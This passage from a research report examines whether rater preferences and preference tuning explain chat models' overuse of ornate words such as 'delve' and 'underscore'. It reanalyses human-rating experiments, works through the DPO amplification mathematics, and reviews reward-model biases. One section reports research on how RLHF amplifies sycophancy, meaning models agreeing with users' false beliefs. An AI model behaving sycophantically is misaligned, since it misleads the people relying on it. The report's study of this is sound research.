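"Speedy" is the ordinary placebo. Like "intricate", it is longer and much rarer than the word it replaces, but it isn't formal. It lowers the score by 0.15 points, which suggests that this reward model penalizes rare words. "Intricate" raises the score by 0.25 points although it is also rare, so its advantage over the placebo is 0.40 points.

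"Improbable" is a second kind of placebo, a formal word that is not on the list of signature words. It scores 0.30 points higher than "speedy", so most of the reward for "intricate" would be for formality in general, and only 0.10 points would be specific to the word. A general preference for formal words among raters and reward models would not by itself explain why chat models overuse "intricate" and not "improbable". The language model may already have used "intricate" more often before preference tuning, which would have given training more chances to reward it.

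Real results would be averages over hundreds of such sentences, and they would help to decide between the three views:

- If people choose the signature versions more often than the placebo swaps would predict, and reward models also score them higher, this supports the view that the preference starts with raters.
- If only the reward models favour the signature versions, they have added a taste of their own.
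- If neither does, or both favour the plainer words, then the overused words must have reached the chat model by another route.

No published study seems to have swapped signature words and reported the reward-model scores. The closest is an experiment on essay-marking programs. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) tested claims that such programs favour obscure and difficult vocabulary. It substituted words of similar meaning for the 10% of words in each essay that most influenced the mark and the 10% that least influenced it. Across three programs, the marks changed by only 4.2% on average, even though the replacements often altered the meaning of a sentence.

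This suggests that an automatic scorer doesn't have to depend heavily on particular words. But the programs are older than today's reward models and were trained on essay marks, not on choices between answers. The replacements also weren't designed to make the essays plainer or more ornate, so an average over all of them can't show whether replacing a plain word with an ornate one raised or lowered an essay's mark.

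## How large is the human preference, and whose is it?

Nobody has yet tested people's preferences with texts that differ only in their ornate words, so the best estimates of the human preference come from Juzek and Ward's two experiments. The later one found a preference share of 52.4% for ornate words, and the earlier one found no clear preference. Each result is less certain than it looks, and the participants may have differed from the raters whose ratings helped train the first chat models.

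### Testing 52.4% against an even split

The later experiment's 4,039 ratings came from 213 people and 30 pairs of abstracts, but the chi-square test treats them as independent. If the high-score version in one pair happens to be better written, most of the 135 or so people who rate that pair may prefer it for reasons unrelated to the candidate words, and the test would still count each of their ratings as separate evidence.

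Juzek and Ward's regression allows for differences between pairs and between participants, but its z value of 33.20 compares the preference share with zero. The z value is the estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the experiment. Juzek and Ward do not report a test against 0.5, but their figures are enough to calculate it:

- Standard error: 0.524 / 33.20 ≈ 0.0158
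- z against an even split: (0.524 − 0.5) / 0.0158 ≈ 1.5
- p ≈ 0.13

If people had no preference, about one experiment in eight would show a gap at least this large in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49.3% to 55.5%, or from −0.03 to +0.22 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. The standard error is twice what independent ratings would give, so the 4,039 ratings provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

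The chi-square result is good evidence that people like these participants lean towards the high-score versions of these 30 pairs. The rater explanation requires the same to hold for other pairs made in the same way, which is tested by comparing the regression result with 0.5. A slight preference is still the best guess, but the experiment doesn't establish it by the usual standard.

The uncertainty could be larger still. The regression results include a variance of 0.104 between participants. Taken literally, that is a standard deviation of 32 percentage points in personal preference shares, with some people choosing the high-score version about 20% of the time and others about 84%. That seems far too much for abstracts that differed so little. A variance that large would also raise the standard error to about 0.027 and lower z to 0.9. The reported standard error fits a model that treated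 a participant's tendency as new for every pair, which would mix ordinary noise into the participant variance. The published figures therefore don't show how much participants differed.

### Too few pairs

The variance between pairs, 0.006, corresponds to a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points, about three times the average preference of 2.4 points, though Juzek and Ward describe it as low. If the pairs' true shares follow a bell curve around 52.4%, most readers would prefer the low-score version in about 38% of pairs. Some of this variation may come from the candidate words, since readers may like some and dislike others. The rest comes from whatever else differed between the two versions.

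More raters would not have solved this problem. With 30 pairs and unlimited ratings, the standard error would still be √(0.006/30), or about 0.014, and z would reach only 1.7. Adding pairs would have helped much more. About 5,000 ratings spread over 250 pairs would have an 80% chance of detecting a preference share of 52.4%, if participants' tastes don't differ much.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) gives an idea of how many raters each text needs. Participants in the United States scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100, with half reading the answers and half hearing them. For written answers, the reliability of one person's scores was only 0.24, where 1 means perfect agreement. Averaging about nine people's scores raised it to 0.74. Those answers probably differed more than Juzek and Ward's abstracts did, so a subtle pair may need more than nine raters.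 Still, 135 per pair is well past the point where extra raters are the best use of money. Broukhim and colleagues also accounted for each participant's consistent personal tendency across all the answers, and an analysis of Juzek and Ward's ratings should do the same.

### What the earlier experiment could have detected

The earlier experiment had 607 ratings of pairs in which one abstract contained words like "delves". Juzek and Ward had calculated beforehand how many ratings they needed, but they excluded more participants than expected and fell well short of that number.

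Even if all 607 ratings were independent, the experiment could reliably detect only shifts of about 5.7 percentage points or more from an even split. It had about a 22% chance of detecting a share of 52.4%. The actual test was weaker because it compared these ratings with 1,215 ratings of control pairs, which also vary by chance, so the smallest shift it could reliably detect was about 7 points. A non-significant result was therefore likely even if people had a slight preference.

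The pairs without "delve" in the first sentence are the fairest comparison with the later experiment. Assuming that they received half of the ratings, about 303, participants chose the abstract with signature words about 157 times. One can ask how much more probable this result is if the true share is 52.4% than if it is 50%:

(0.524 / 0.5)^157 × (0.476 / 0.5)^146 ≈ 1.2

The data are thus only 1.2 times as likely under a slight preference as under none, so they barely distinguish the two. A similar calculation for the later experiment, using the standard error of 0.0158, gives a ratio of about 3. That overstates the evidence for a preference, because the calculation uses 52.4%, the value that fits those data best. Combining the later experiment with these pairs gives an average share of 52.2% and a p-value of about 0.11.

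The two experiments rule out a strong general preference for ornate words in scientific abstracts, at least among people like the participants. A true share of 60% is far outside the later experiment's confidence interval. Together, the results are consistent with anything from no preference to a share of about 55%.

### Who took part

A preference measured in one group may not hold in another, and companies publish little about their raters. OpenAI's early papers are a partial exception. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) includes a voluntary survey of the people who compared summaries for the company. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) has a similar survey of the raters for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The table compares these raters with the participants in the experiments.

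| Group | Size | Location or nationality |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's raters, 2020 survey | 21 respondents | 45% American, 30% Filipino |
| OpenAI's raters, 2022 survey | About 19 respondents | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American |
| Juzek and Ward, earlier experiment | 201 recruited | India |
| Juzek and Ward, later experiment | 400 recruited | 90% Africa, 10% Southeast Asia |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues, jargon | Three per pair | United States and United Kingdom |

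The surveys are very small (22% of the later one is about four people), and they don't cover everyone who later worked on ChatGPT. But three nationalities outside Africa made up 61% of the 2022 respondents, so a sample that is 90% African resembles those respondents only loosely.

The experiments can't show whether raters' location matters, because no two groups rated the same texts. Bharadwaj and colleagues' American and British judges mostly rejected jargon, while Juzek and Ward's mainly African participants slightly favoured formal words. The difference could equally come from the raters or from the words, which were technical terms such as "adipocyte lipolysis" in the first study and formal words such as "necessitate" in the second. A direct test would be to show both groups the same pairs. Detecting a difference of 2.4 points between them would take about 6,800 ratings from each group.

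### Whether "delve" comes from African English

The best-known theory about whose taste chat models reflect comes from Alex Hern's April 2024 article in *The Guardian*. Hern claimed that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. He argued that African workers who helped train the models supplied examples in their own English, so ChatGPT ended up writing "slightly like an African". Ugwuanyi (2026) quotes and disputes this argument in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*.

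Two searches of large text collections failed to support Hern's claim about frequency. Juzek and Ward looked up their 21 focal words in the International Corpus of English, which is divided by national variety, and found no sign that the words were especially common in any one variety.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because most of the collections have only about a million words. Juzek and Ward found "delve" 1.21 times per million words in Wikipedia. At that rate, a typical collection would contain it about once. If Nigerians used the word three times as often, their collection might contain it three or four times, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

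Ugwuanyi used a much larger source, the News on the Web corpus, which collects online news from 2010 onwards. The phrase "delve into" was most frequent in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. The phrase's overall rate was stable at about 1.5 to 1.7 per million words from 2018 to 2022, then rose to 4.68 in 2023. If the country ranking includes the years after 2022, it may partly reflect where journalists took up chatbots fastest. News is also not business English, so Hern's exact claim remains untested, and there is no good evidence for it.

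Even if Hern were right about Nigerian usage, that would not show that raters prefer these words. Workers who write example answers can pass on their vocabulary through SFT without anyone preferring it. For preference tuning to have the same effect, raters would have to choose answers that contain words common in their own English. They might, but they might also fail to notice words they see every day.

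### Age and the rating task

Juzek and Ward suggest two other reasons why raters might favour these words. One is that raters tend to be young, and young people often lead changes in language. Almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before chat models appeared, so training on young raters' choices may have accelerated that change. The participants' average age was about 30 in both experiments. Comparing younger with older participants would be an obvious first check, although the later experiment could detect only a large difference.

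This explanation fits words that were already slowly becoming more common, but it leaves the size of the effect unexplained. If young people's own use of a word had risen only modestly, their choices would have to favour it far more than their writing does to explain the effect.

The other possible reason is that the task hurries raters, who then take formal vocabulary as a sign of quality. Researchers could test this by giving half of the participants a strict time limit. If haste is the cause, the preference should be stronger in that half, and similar among participants in Nigeria and the United States.

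Juzek's group has planned a new experiment to collect preference data from people. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2025) listed it as the second of three steps in *Before Ablation*, a seminar presentation. Juzek and colleagues published the first step, a better way to measure how heavily a text uses AI-associated words, in June 2026.

### Readers who recognise the words

Participants may also react differently to words they associate with chatbots. This might explain why the high-score versions with "nuanced" did worse in the later experiment (46.6%) than those without it (54.5%). Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to participants, as "delve" seems to have done earlier. The 21 words they had removed did not include "nuanced", although people had already noticed its rise in scientific papers.

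A difference of 7.9 points between about 8 pairs and the other 22 has a p-value of roughly 0.03, given how much the pairs varied. That would be moderate evidence in a planned test, but with so many words to choose from, one was likely to show a difference this large by chance.

Another explanation doesn't involve recognition. "Nuanced" adds so much to a text's score that a version could be selected for this one word and contain few other formal words. If people like formal vocabulary in general, they would have had less reason to choose that version, even if they were indifferent to "nuanced". This could explain a share near 50%, and 46.6% from about eight pairs is compatible with such a share.

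Other research makes it plausible that some participants were suspicious. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked native English speakers to decide whether articles came from a person or a chat model. The majority vote of five participants who often used such models for writing was wrong on only one of 300 articles. The clue these five mentioned most was vocabulary, including "vibrant", "crucial" and "significantly".

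Four people with little experience of using chat models for writing did little better than chance at telling machine-written articles from human ones. They flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and about half of the human ones. They often treated any "fancy" or uncommon word as a sign of AI, while the experienced users knew which words chat models overuse. Such knowledge doesn't always carry over to another model. One of the five experienced users relied especially on vocabulary and had never used Anthropic's Claude. On a set that included articles by Claude, this person missed 20% of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones.

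This complicates the main strength of Juzek and Ward's later experiment. Removing "delve" and "realm" should keep people who know these famous words from recognising them, but it would not help with participants who suspect every fancy word. The filter also left in "crucial" and "pivotal", which earlier research had linked to chat models. However, Russell and colleagues asked people to look for machine writing, but Juzek and Ward asked only which abstract they preferred, so many of their participants may never have thought about who wrote the abstracts.

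A few suspicious participants could hide a larger preference among the rest. If one participant in ten recognised the vocabulary and always rejected the high-score version, the others would have to choose it 58% of the time to produce an overall share of 52.4%. If only one in twenty did so, the others would have to choose it 55% of the time.

### Whether recognition changes what people prefer

In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) showed ten language-technology researchers Chinese, Russian and Arabic texts, and asked them to choose among a human text and two machine-written versions or reject all three. The annotators generally preferred the human text where they could almost always identify it, but chose a machine version at least two-thirds of the time where they often could not.

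The second finding is weak evidence, because two of the three texts were machine-written and picking at random would also select a machine version two-thirds of the time. The preference for recognised human text is better evidence, because random picking would select the human version only a third of the time. But recognition may not have caused that preference. Annotators said that machine-written essays lacked coherence and depth, which would make an essay both easier to identify and less enjoyable. A better test would show people the same text under different labels, telling some that a person wrote it and others that a machine did.

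People who know a word's reputation don't all react to it in the same way. In April 2024, the investor Paul Graham posted that "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. According to Ugwuanyi, many Nigerians and others objected in reply that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before chatbots. Such a reader may know that others associate "delve" with ChatGPT and still consider it normal English. The share of suspicious raters could therefore differ by country even if everyone has heard the same claim.

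### Why ratings collected now can't settle what raters preferred in 2022

Juzek and Ward ran both experiments after Graham's post, whereas the raters for the first version of ChatGPT worked before anyone associated these words with it. If suspicion now makes people less likely to prefer text with these words, the earlier raters may have liked the words more than the experiments suggest.

The 52.4% could instead overstate the earlier preference. These words have become much more common in human writing since 2022, so a word that seemed pretentious to a rater then may seem normal to a reader now. Nobody knows how strong either effect is, so the 52.4% can't be adjusted to estimate the earlier preference.

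The answers raters compare have also changed. Early models made more mistakes, so a formal answer may more often have competed with a confused or incomplete one. Recruiting people who have never heard of ChatGPT would remove the suspicion, but they would probably differ from the original raters in other ways.

Choices recorded at the time would be better evidence. OpenAI was storing its raters' comparisons of summaries in a central database by 2020, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. With access to such records, researchers could check whether the chosen answers contained more signature words than the rejected ones. They would still have to separate the effect of the words from that of other differences between the answers, and they would need many comparisons. Detecting that raters chose the answer with a particular word 52.4% of the time would take about 3,400 pairs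 in which only one answer contained it. If 1% of pairs met that condition, researchers would need about 340,000 comparisons. Testing a list of words together would reduce that number, but would measure only the average preference across the list.

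## Can a slight preference produce heavy overuse?

Juzek and Ward's participants chose the abstract with more candidate words only 52.4% of the time, yet Llama Instruct used the verb "underscore" 29 times as often as Llama Base did. Juzek and Ward suggest that minor preferences become entrenched "when scaled up" in training, but they don't calculate how much scaling up this would take. The mathematics of preference tuning allows a rough check.

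### How a score difference changes word use

In its standard form, preference tuning tries to raise the reward model's score while keeping the chat model close to where it started. It maximises:

average score − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The second term is a penalty equal to β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from its starting point. The KL divergence is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the new model writes. The developer chooses β. At β = 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable receives a penalty of 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23 points. The smaller β is, the further the model can move from its starting point to raise its score.

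*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, builds on the known solution to this problem. Under the best possible model, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model, r is the score, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Now take two answers that differ in one word, with "intricate" in the first and "complex" in the second. Dividing one probability by the other removes Z(x), because it is the same for both:

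new odds of "intricate" = old odds × exp(d / β)

where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. Ideal training would therefore multiply the odds of the word by exp(d / β). The model gains d points whenever it writes "intricate" instead of "complex", but each further shift towards the word costs more than the last. The best stopping point is where the next shift would cost as much as it gains.

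If the reward model has learned the raters' preference share P exactly, then d = ln(P / (1 − P)), and the multiplier becomes:

(P / (1 − P))^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, the multiplier is the raters' odds raised to the tenth power, so a slight preference, with odds of 1.10 to 1, produces a multiplier of 2.6. The same multiplier applies to DPO.

### The numbers for "underscore"

A preference share of 52.4% corresponds to a score difference of 0.096 points. At β = 0.1, one round of ideal training would multiply the odds of the favoured version by about 2.6. Matching the 29-fold rise in the use of "underscore" in one round would require a β of about 0.028.

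Published values of β vary widely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) used 0.1 in what it calls a standard DPO pipeline. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used 0.05 for most of its DPO runs. Methods that train against a separate reward model sometimes use lower values. *Reward Bias Substitution* used 0.02 in one run, and *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) started a run at 0.01. The table shows the formula's results across this range.

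| β | Multiplier from a 52.4% share | Share needed for a 29-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 58% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 54% |
| 0.028 | 29 | 52.4% |
| 0.02 | 120 | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 50.8% |

So a barely visible preference could, in principle, produce heavy overuse. With more usual DPO settings, though, it would explain only part of the rise in one round of training. A low β can also cause faulty output. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* had to raise β from 0.05 to 0.2 for one 70-billion-parameter model because, at the lower value, the model ended its answers by counting upwards or repeating itself.

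The 15,000 in the last row shouldn't be taken literally, because the formula describes the best possible model, and real training stops far short of that. Even at β = 0.1, the formula would multiply the odds of an answer that scores one point higher by about 22,000. A model that reached this optimum would write almost nothing except its highest-scoring answers. The real multiplier for a word could therefore be much smaller than the table suggests.

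Values of β from different recipes aren't strictly comparable either. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a β of 0.02 with one reward model may be a stronger or weaker push than 0.05 with another.

The formula also applies to odds, so its effect on a word's frequency depends on how common the word already was. A multiplier of 2.6 would raise the share of times a model chooses "underscores" from 1% to about 2.6%, or from 20% to only about 40%. If the model already chose the word more than about 3.4% of the time, its frequency could not rise 29-fold unless the model also started writing more sentences where the word could fit.

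### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

The 52.4% preference is for a group of words together. Juzek and Ward's high-score abstracts scored 5.5 points higher on their word score than the low-score ones, and a single "underscore" accounts for 2.83 of those points. If raters' liking for a word were proportional to that score, "underscore" would get about half of the 0.096 points. Its multiplier at β = 0.1 would be 1.6, and matching the 29-fold rise would require a β of about 0.015. If five words shared the preference equally, each would have a multiplier of only 1.2.

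The 52.4% estimate is uncertain. At β = 0.1, its 95% confidence interval corresponds to multipliers from about 0.75 to 9, so the data don't rule out a slight fall in use.

The 29-fold figure probably overstates the increase that needs explaining. It is based on only about ten uses of "underscore" by Llama Base, and words with an unusually low count in the base sample tend to rank near the top of a list sorted by percentage increase.

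Some of the rise may also come from SFT, which would leave less for preference tuning to explain. If SFT had already made "underscore" five times as common, preference tuning would need to multiply its frequency by only about six, and a β of 0.054 would be enough. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gives an example of a word that became common during SFT. Parikh asked successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, to "pick a word" about 200 times each. The base model never produced "serendipity". After SFT, it was the most common answer, at 14%. DPO then reduced it to 7%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%. Picking a single word is very different from writing an abstract, and part of the increase after SFT may only reflect the model learning to answer questions.

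*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found that DPO, the later training stage, increased the use of a Mandarin phrase more than SFT did. The phrase is *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), which five commercial models use 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people do. In the Tülu 3 family of open models, SFT added 0.02 uses per 10,000 characters and DPO added 0.15. In OLMo 2, the increases were 0.08 and 0.12. The share of a rise that comes from SFT therefore seems to differ between expressions, and nobody has measured it for "underscore" in Llama.

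### Reasons to expect a larger effect

Careless ratings make a preference look weaker than it is. If 30% of the ratings that Juzek and Ward kept were random clicks, the attentive participants must have chosen the high-score version 53.4% of the time to give 52.4% overall. That preference would imply a multiplier of about 4 at β = 0.1. But a reward model also learns from careless choices, so this correction matters only if the raters who trained the model were more attentive than the participants in the experiment.

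Repeated training could matter more. If each round starts from the previous round's model, the multipliers compound. Three rounds at β = 0.1 would give a multiplier of about 18, and four would give 47. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in several rounds. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the latest chat model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and a reward model chose the best one for the next round of SFT.

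Choosing the best of several answers amplifies a single word fairly weakly, though. If candidate answers' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, a rare word worth 0.096 points would be only about 21% more common in answers chosen as the best of 30 than in all answers, because other differences usually determine which answer scores highest. Five such rounds would multiply the word's use by 2.6, the same as one ideal step at β = 0.1, but the increases may not compound this way. In simulations with thousands of sets of preferences, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) found that repeated rounds could settle down, collapse onto a few answers or oscillate, depending on the settings.

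A reward model that exaggerates the raters' preference would have the largest effect, because the formula raises any exaggeration to a high power. If raters chose a word 52.4% of the time but the reward model scored it as if they had chosen it 60% of the time, the multiplier at β = 0.1 would rise from 2.6 to 58. The jargon experiment found no such exaggeration, but reward models can learn formatting preferences from very little data.

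### How few examples can bias a reward model

Zhang and colleagues (not the team that studied typicality) tested how much biased data it takes to make a reward model favour bold text or lists. They started with up to 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and deleted every example with the formatting being tested. Then they added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs that differed only in formatting.

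The table shows how often the reward model scored the formatted version higher, counting a tie as half a win.

| Biased pairs added | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The 0.70% mixture contained at most about 500 biased pairs, and the 0.14% mixture about 100.

Zhang and colleagues next used biased and unbiased reward models to train chat models. After ordinary DPO at β = 0.1, every chat model used more bold text and lists, including the one whose reward model had seen no formatted examples. In a second experiment, they repeated DPO over three rounds, and the bias grew further as the chat model kept writing new answers and the reward model kept scoring them. The first round, with 20,000 prompts, had about as much effect as ordinary DPO with all 60,000. Their explanation is that a model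 can change its formatting much more easily than it can improve its content.

Juzek and Ward cite this work as evidence that subtle differences in preference can greatly change a model's behaviour, but it supports that claim less strongly than they suggest. The biased pairs were rare, but every one favoured the formatted answer, so the experiment shows that a reward model can learn from a few perfectly consistent examples. Learning from preferences that split 52 to 48 is a different problem, because almost half of the examples go against the majority preference.

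Another part of the same study shows something closer to a slight preference. It reports how often six features occur in the preferred and rejected answers in 700,000 pairs, and how FsfairX, a reward model trained on those pairs, scores each feature. The middle column below is calculated from those frequencies.

| Feature | Share of answers with the feature that were the preferred one | How often FsfairX scored the version with it higher |
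|---|---|---|
| Lists | 58% | 68.5% |
| Bold text | 58% | 95.5% |
| Links | 53% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative opening | 52% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 49% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 45% | 15.0% |

FsfairX has the same preference as its training data on all six features, even where the data are almost evenly split. This suggests that a reward model can learn a preference as small as 52%, given enough examples. The last column can't be used in the amplification formula because it measures how often the score rises, not by how much. The training data also come from many sources, and the preferred answers differed from the rejected ones in more than formatting.

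A preference for formatting is probably easier to learn than a preference for a particular word. A list looks much the same whatever the subject, and it repeats its markers several times in one answer. "Underscore" appears in very few answers, and might appear only once in a long one. Its effect on a reader also depends on the sentence around it. Once a reward model favours lists, a chat model can add one to nearly any answer, but it can use "underscore" only in a sentence where the word fits.

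Preference data can contain little evidence about a particular expression, as the Mandarin phrase shows. It appeared in only 86 of the 271,958 preferred answers in Tülu 3's training data and 75 of the rejected ones, so 53% of the answers containing it were preferred. In OLMo 2's data, the counts were 253 and 200, or 56%. After Peng and colleagues adjusted for answer length and the proportion of Chinese text, no clear preference for the phrase remained in either dataset. Yet both models used the phrase more after DPO, possibly because DPO taught them a broader style in which it is common. The comparison is observational, so it can't show whether the preference data caused the increase.

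Training can even raise the probability of a string that no rater preferred. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained Llama 2 to rank answers without any penalty for moving away from the original model. It learned to pick the best answer in 99.5% of unseen lists, but it also began to repeat the meaningless token "textt". Training measured only the difference between good and bad answers, and a shift in the model's internal states had raised the token's probability while hardly changing that difference. Ordinary DPO did not cause this collapse, and "underscore", unlike "textt", is a meaningful word, but the result is another reason to distrust calculations that assume ideal training.

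### Words that accompany good answers

Comparing two answers that differ in one word leaves out much of what happens in training, where the reward model scores whole answers that differ in many ways. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general case. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks. In this report's notation (their β is the inverse of the usual one), the result for a word amounts to:

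new odds = old odds × M₁ / M₀

M₁ is the average of exp(score / β) over the starting model's answers that contain the word, and M₀ is the same average over its answers that don't. If the word adds d points to the score and nothing else differs between the two groups, M₁ / M₀ is exp(d / β), as before.

Training makes a word more common if it tends to appear in the high-scoring answers that the model already writes, even if the reward model doesn't respond to the word itself. For example, if a model uses "underscore" mainly in its more thorough answers, and thorough answers score higher, the word will become more common even if swapping it for "highlight" would leave every score unchanged. Conversely, a word that raters like will become rarer if the model mostly uses it in poor answers.

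When β is large, whether a word becomes more or less common depends on the average scores of answers with and without it. When β is small, a few exceptional answers can matter more. Suppose 99 out of 100 answers with "intricate" score 0.1 points below answers without it, and the other scores 1 point above. Answers with the word score lower on average, but at β = 0.1 the ideal result of training would multiply the word's odds by about 220. Real training would not go that far, but average scores could still wrongly predict whether the word becomes more or less common.

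Shapira and colleagues also show that counting raters' verdicts can mislead. If raters mildly prefer answers with a feature in most pairs but strongly reject them in a few, answers with the feature can still score lower on average. A word that most readers like slightly could therefore lower the average score if it occasionally ruins a sentence.

They tested their theory on many prompts. For each one, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of several ordinary answers made the model more sycophantic as the number of candidates grew. It made the model less sycophantic on the other prompts.

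Researchers could run a similar test for words without human raters. They could sample answers from a model after SFT, compare the scores of those with and without "underscore", and check whether preference tuning made the word more common on the prompts where answers containing it scored higher. Tülu 3 and OLMo would be suitable because their developers release a version from each stage of training.

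## What weak or absent preferences imply for other explanations

The experiments on people are consistent with a slight preference for signature words or with none. If a better experiment found none, the rater explanation would lose most of its support. Preference tuning could still be a cause, because a faulty reward model can promote a word that raters don't care about, and training can change the use of words that no one scored.

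### How much a null result can rule out

A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected a preference large enough to matter. The early test of words like "delves" found no clear preference, but it was too small to detect one of that size.

How large a preference must be to explain overuse depends on training. Under the formula for ideal preference tuning, a word's odds double when its score advantage is β ln 2. At β = 0.1, that is 0.07 points, or a preference share of 51.7%. If raters are indifferent, an experiment needs about 5,000 independent ratings for an 80% chance of ruling out a share that high. At β = 0.05, the share is 50.9%, and ruling it out takes about 21,000 ratings. Human experiments can therefore show that raters' taste is too weak to be the main cause of overuse, but showing that it contributes nothing would take a very large number of ratings.

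A weak preference also leaves some of the overuse to be explained by other causes. If one round of training on a 52.4% preference made "underscore" 2.6 times as common, other causes would have to account for roughly a further elevenfold increase to match its rise in Llama.

Reward models are much cheaper to test than human raters, but a null result for one reward model is weak evidence about others, and companies rarely release the ones they use to train their language models.

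### What each result would support

Suppose researchers ran a word-swap probe on both people and the reward model used in training, with neutral swaps for comparison. The table shows what each outcome would suggest.

| Who favours the words | Explanations that gain | What would help to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Raters and the reward model | Rater taste | Retrain the reward model without the pairs in which only one answer has the words. If it still favours them, it probably didn't learn this from those choices. |
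| Only the reward model | Reward-model error | Correct the reward model, repeat preference tuning, and check whether the words become rarer. |
| Only raters | Rater taste if the developer used DPO, which needs no reward model; otherwise the same explanations as in the last row | Compare chat models trained on the same choices with DPO and with the reward model. |
| Neither | SFT examples, imitation of other models, pretraining text, narrowing of word choice | Count the words in the training examples and in the model's output after each stage. |

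These explanations can all be partly true, so a result in the top row would not exclude the others. In the bottom row, they make different predictions:

- If pretraining text is the cause, the base model should already overuse the words.
- If the model copied its SFT examples, the words should be common in those examples and rise during SFT.
- If it imitated another model, the rise should depend on using machine-written examples, and the words should match that model's favourites.
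- If word choice narrowed, a favourite like "underscore" should replace "highlight" and "emphasize", while the total for all three stays about the same.

The cause of overuse also affects how developers can reduce it. Juzek and Ward suggest intervening in preference datasets. That would help if raters' choices are the cause, but if the model copied the words from its SFT examples, developers would need to filter those examples instead.

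### Preference tuning without raters who like the words

A reward model can have a stronger preference than any visible in preference data, as with the Mandarin phrase "not X, but Y". After adjusting for length and language, Peng and colleagues found no clear preference for the phrase in the preference data for two open models. They also tested five other reward models on answers in which the contrast was unnecessary, including a version of each answer that reversed the phrase to "Y, not X" without changing the meaning.

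Three of the reward models (FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias) scored the original order higher in 68 to 77% of the pairs that were not ties. When Peng and colleagues kept only pairs that another language model had rated equal in general quality, the same three still scored the original higher in 73 to 78%. A fourth, ArmoRM, had a weaker preference for the original, and InternLM2 tended to score the reversed order higher. A researcher who had tested only InternLM2 would have concluded that reward models give the phrase lower scores.

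Two LLM judges also leaned towards the phrase when nothing in the context called for it. On a scale where 0.5 is a tie, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave it an average of 0.63 against a version that simply asserted Y, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 0.52. Each judge's preference was almost the same when the contrast was useful, so they seem to respond more to the phrase's form than to its purpose.

This seems to match the second row of the table, but Peng and colleagues did not show the pairs to human raters, who may like the phrase too. These scores also don't explain why the two open models used the phrase more after DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model.

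Training can also promote a word that neither raters nor a reward model favour, if the word tends to appear in answers that score well for other reasons. A word-swap probe would then correctly show no reward for the word, even though preference tuning had made it more common.

A stranger possibility is that models may overuse ornate words because of the kind of internal shift that made Llama 2 repeat "textt". In four training runs that had collapsed, Li and colleagues found that this shift had lowered the average log-probability of both good and bad answers by 15 to 65 units per token, but had changed the difference between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 units.

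The repeated text was often meaningless, but after training on ranked answers about driving, two of the 17 base models tested mostly cycled through forms of a single word, "collision" in one and "crash" in the other. Ordinary DPO and supervised training without any ranking both produced the same kind of shift without a collapse. Nobody has shown that a milder version of this shift makes words like "underscore" more frequent. But because such shifts occur, the absence of a reward for a word doesn't prove that preference tuning left its frequency unchanged.

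### What comparisons with a base model can show

Researchers can also check when in training the overuse appears. If a model already overuses a word before preference tuning starts, raters' choices in that round can't have caused it. Two of the best-known comparisons can't settle this because they leave out the stage between pretraining and preference tuning.

Juzek and Ward tested how predictable human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites were to Llama 2 Base and Chat. They measured per-word entropy, which is lower when a model's probability is concentrated on fewer possible next words.

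Entropy was lower for Chat than for Base on both kinds of text, by 0.565 for human abstracts and 0.747 for ChatGPT's. The extra drop of 0.182 for ChatGPT's abstracts shows that something in the training after the base stage made text like ChatGPT's especially predictable to the model. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that they can't tell whether the overused words or some other feature of the text caused the extra drop.

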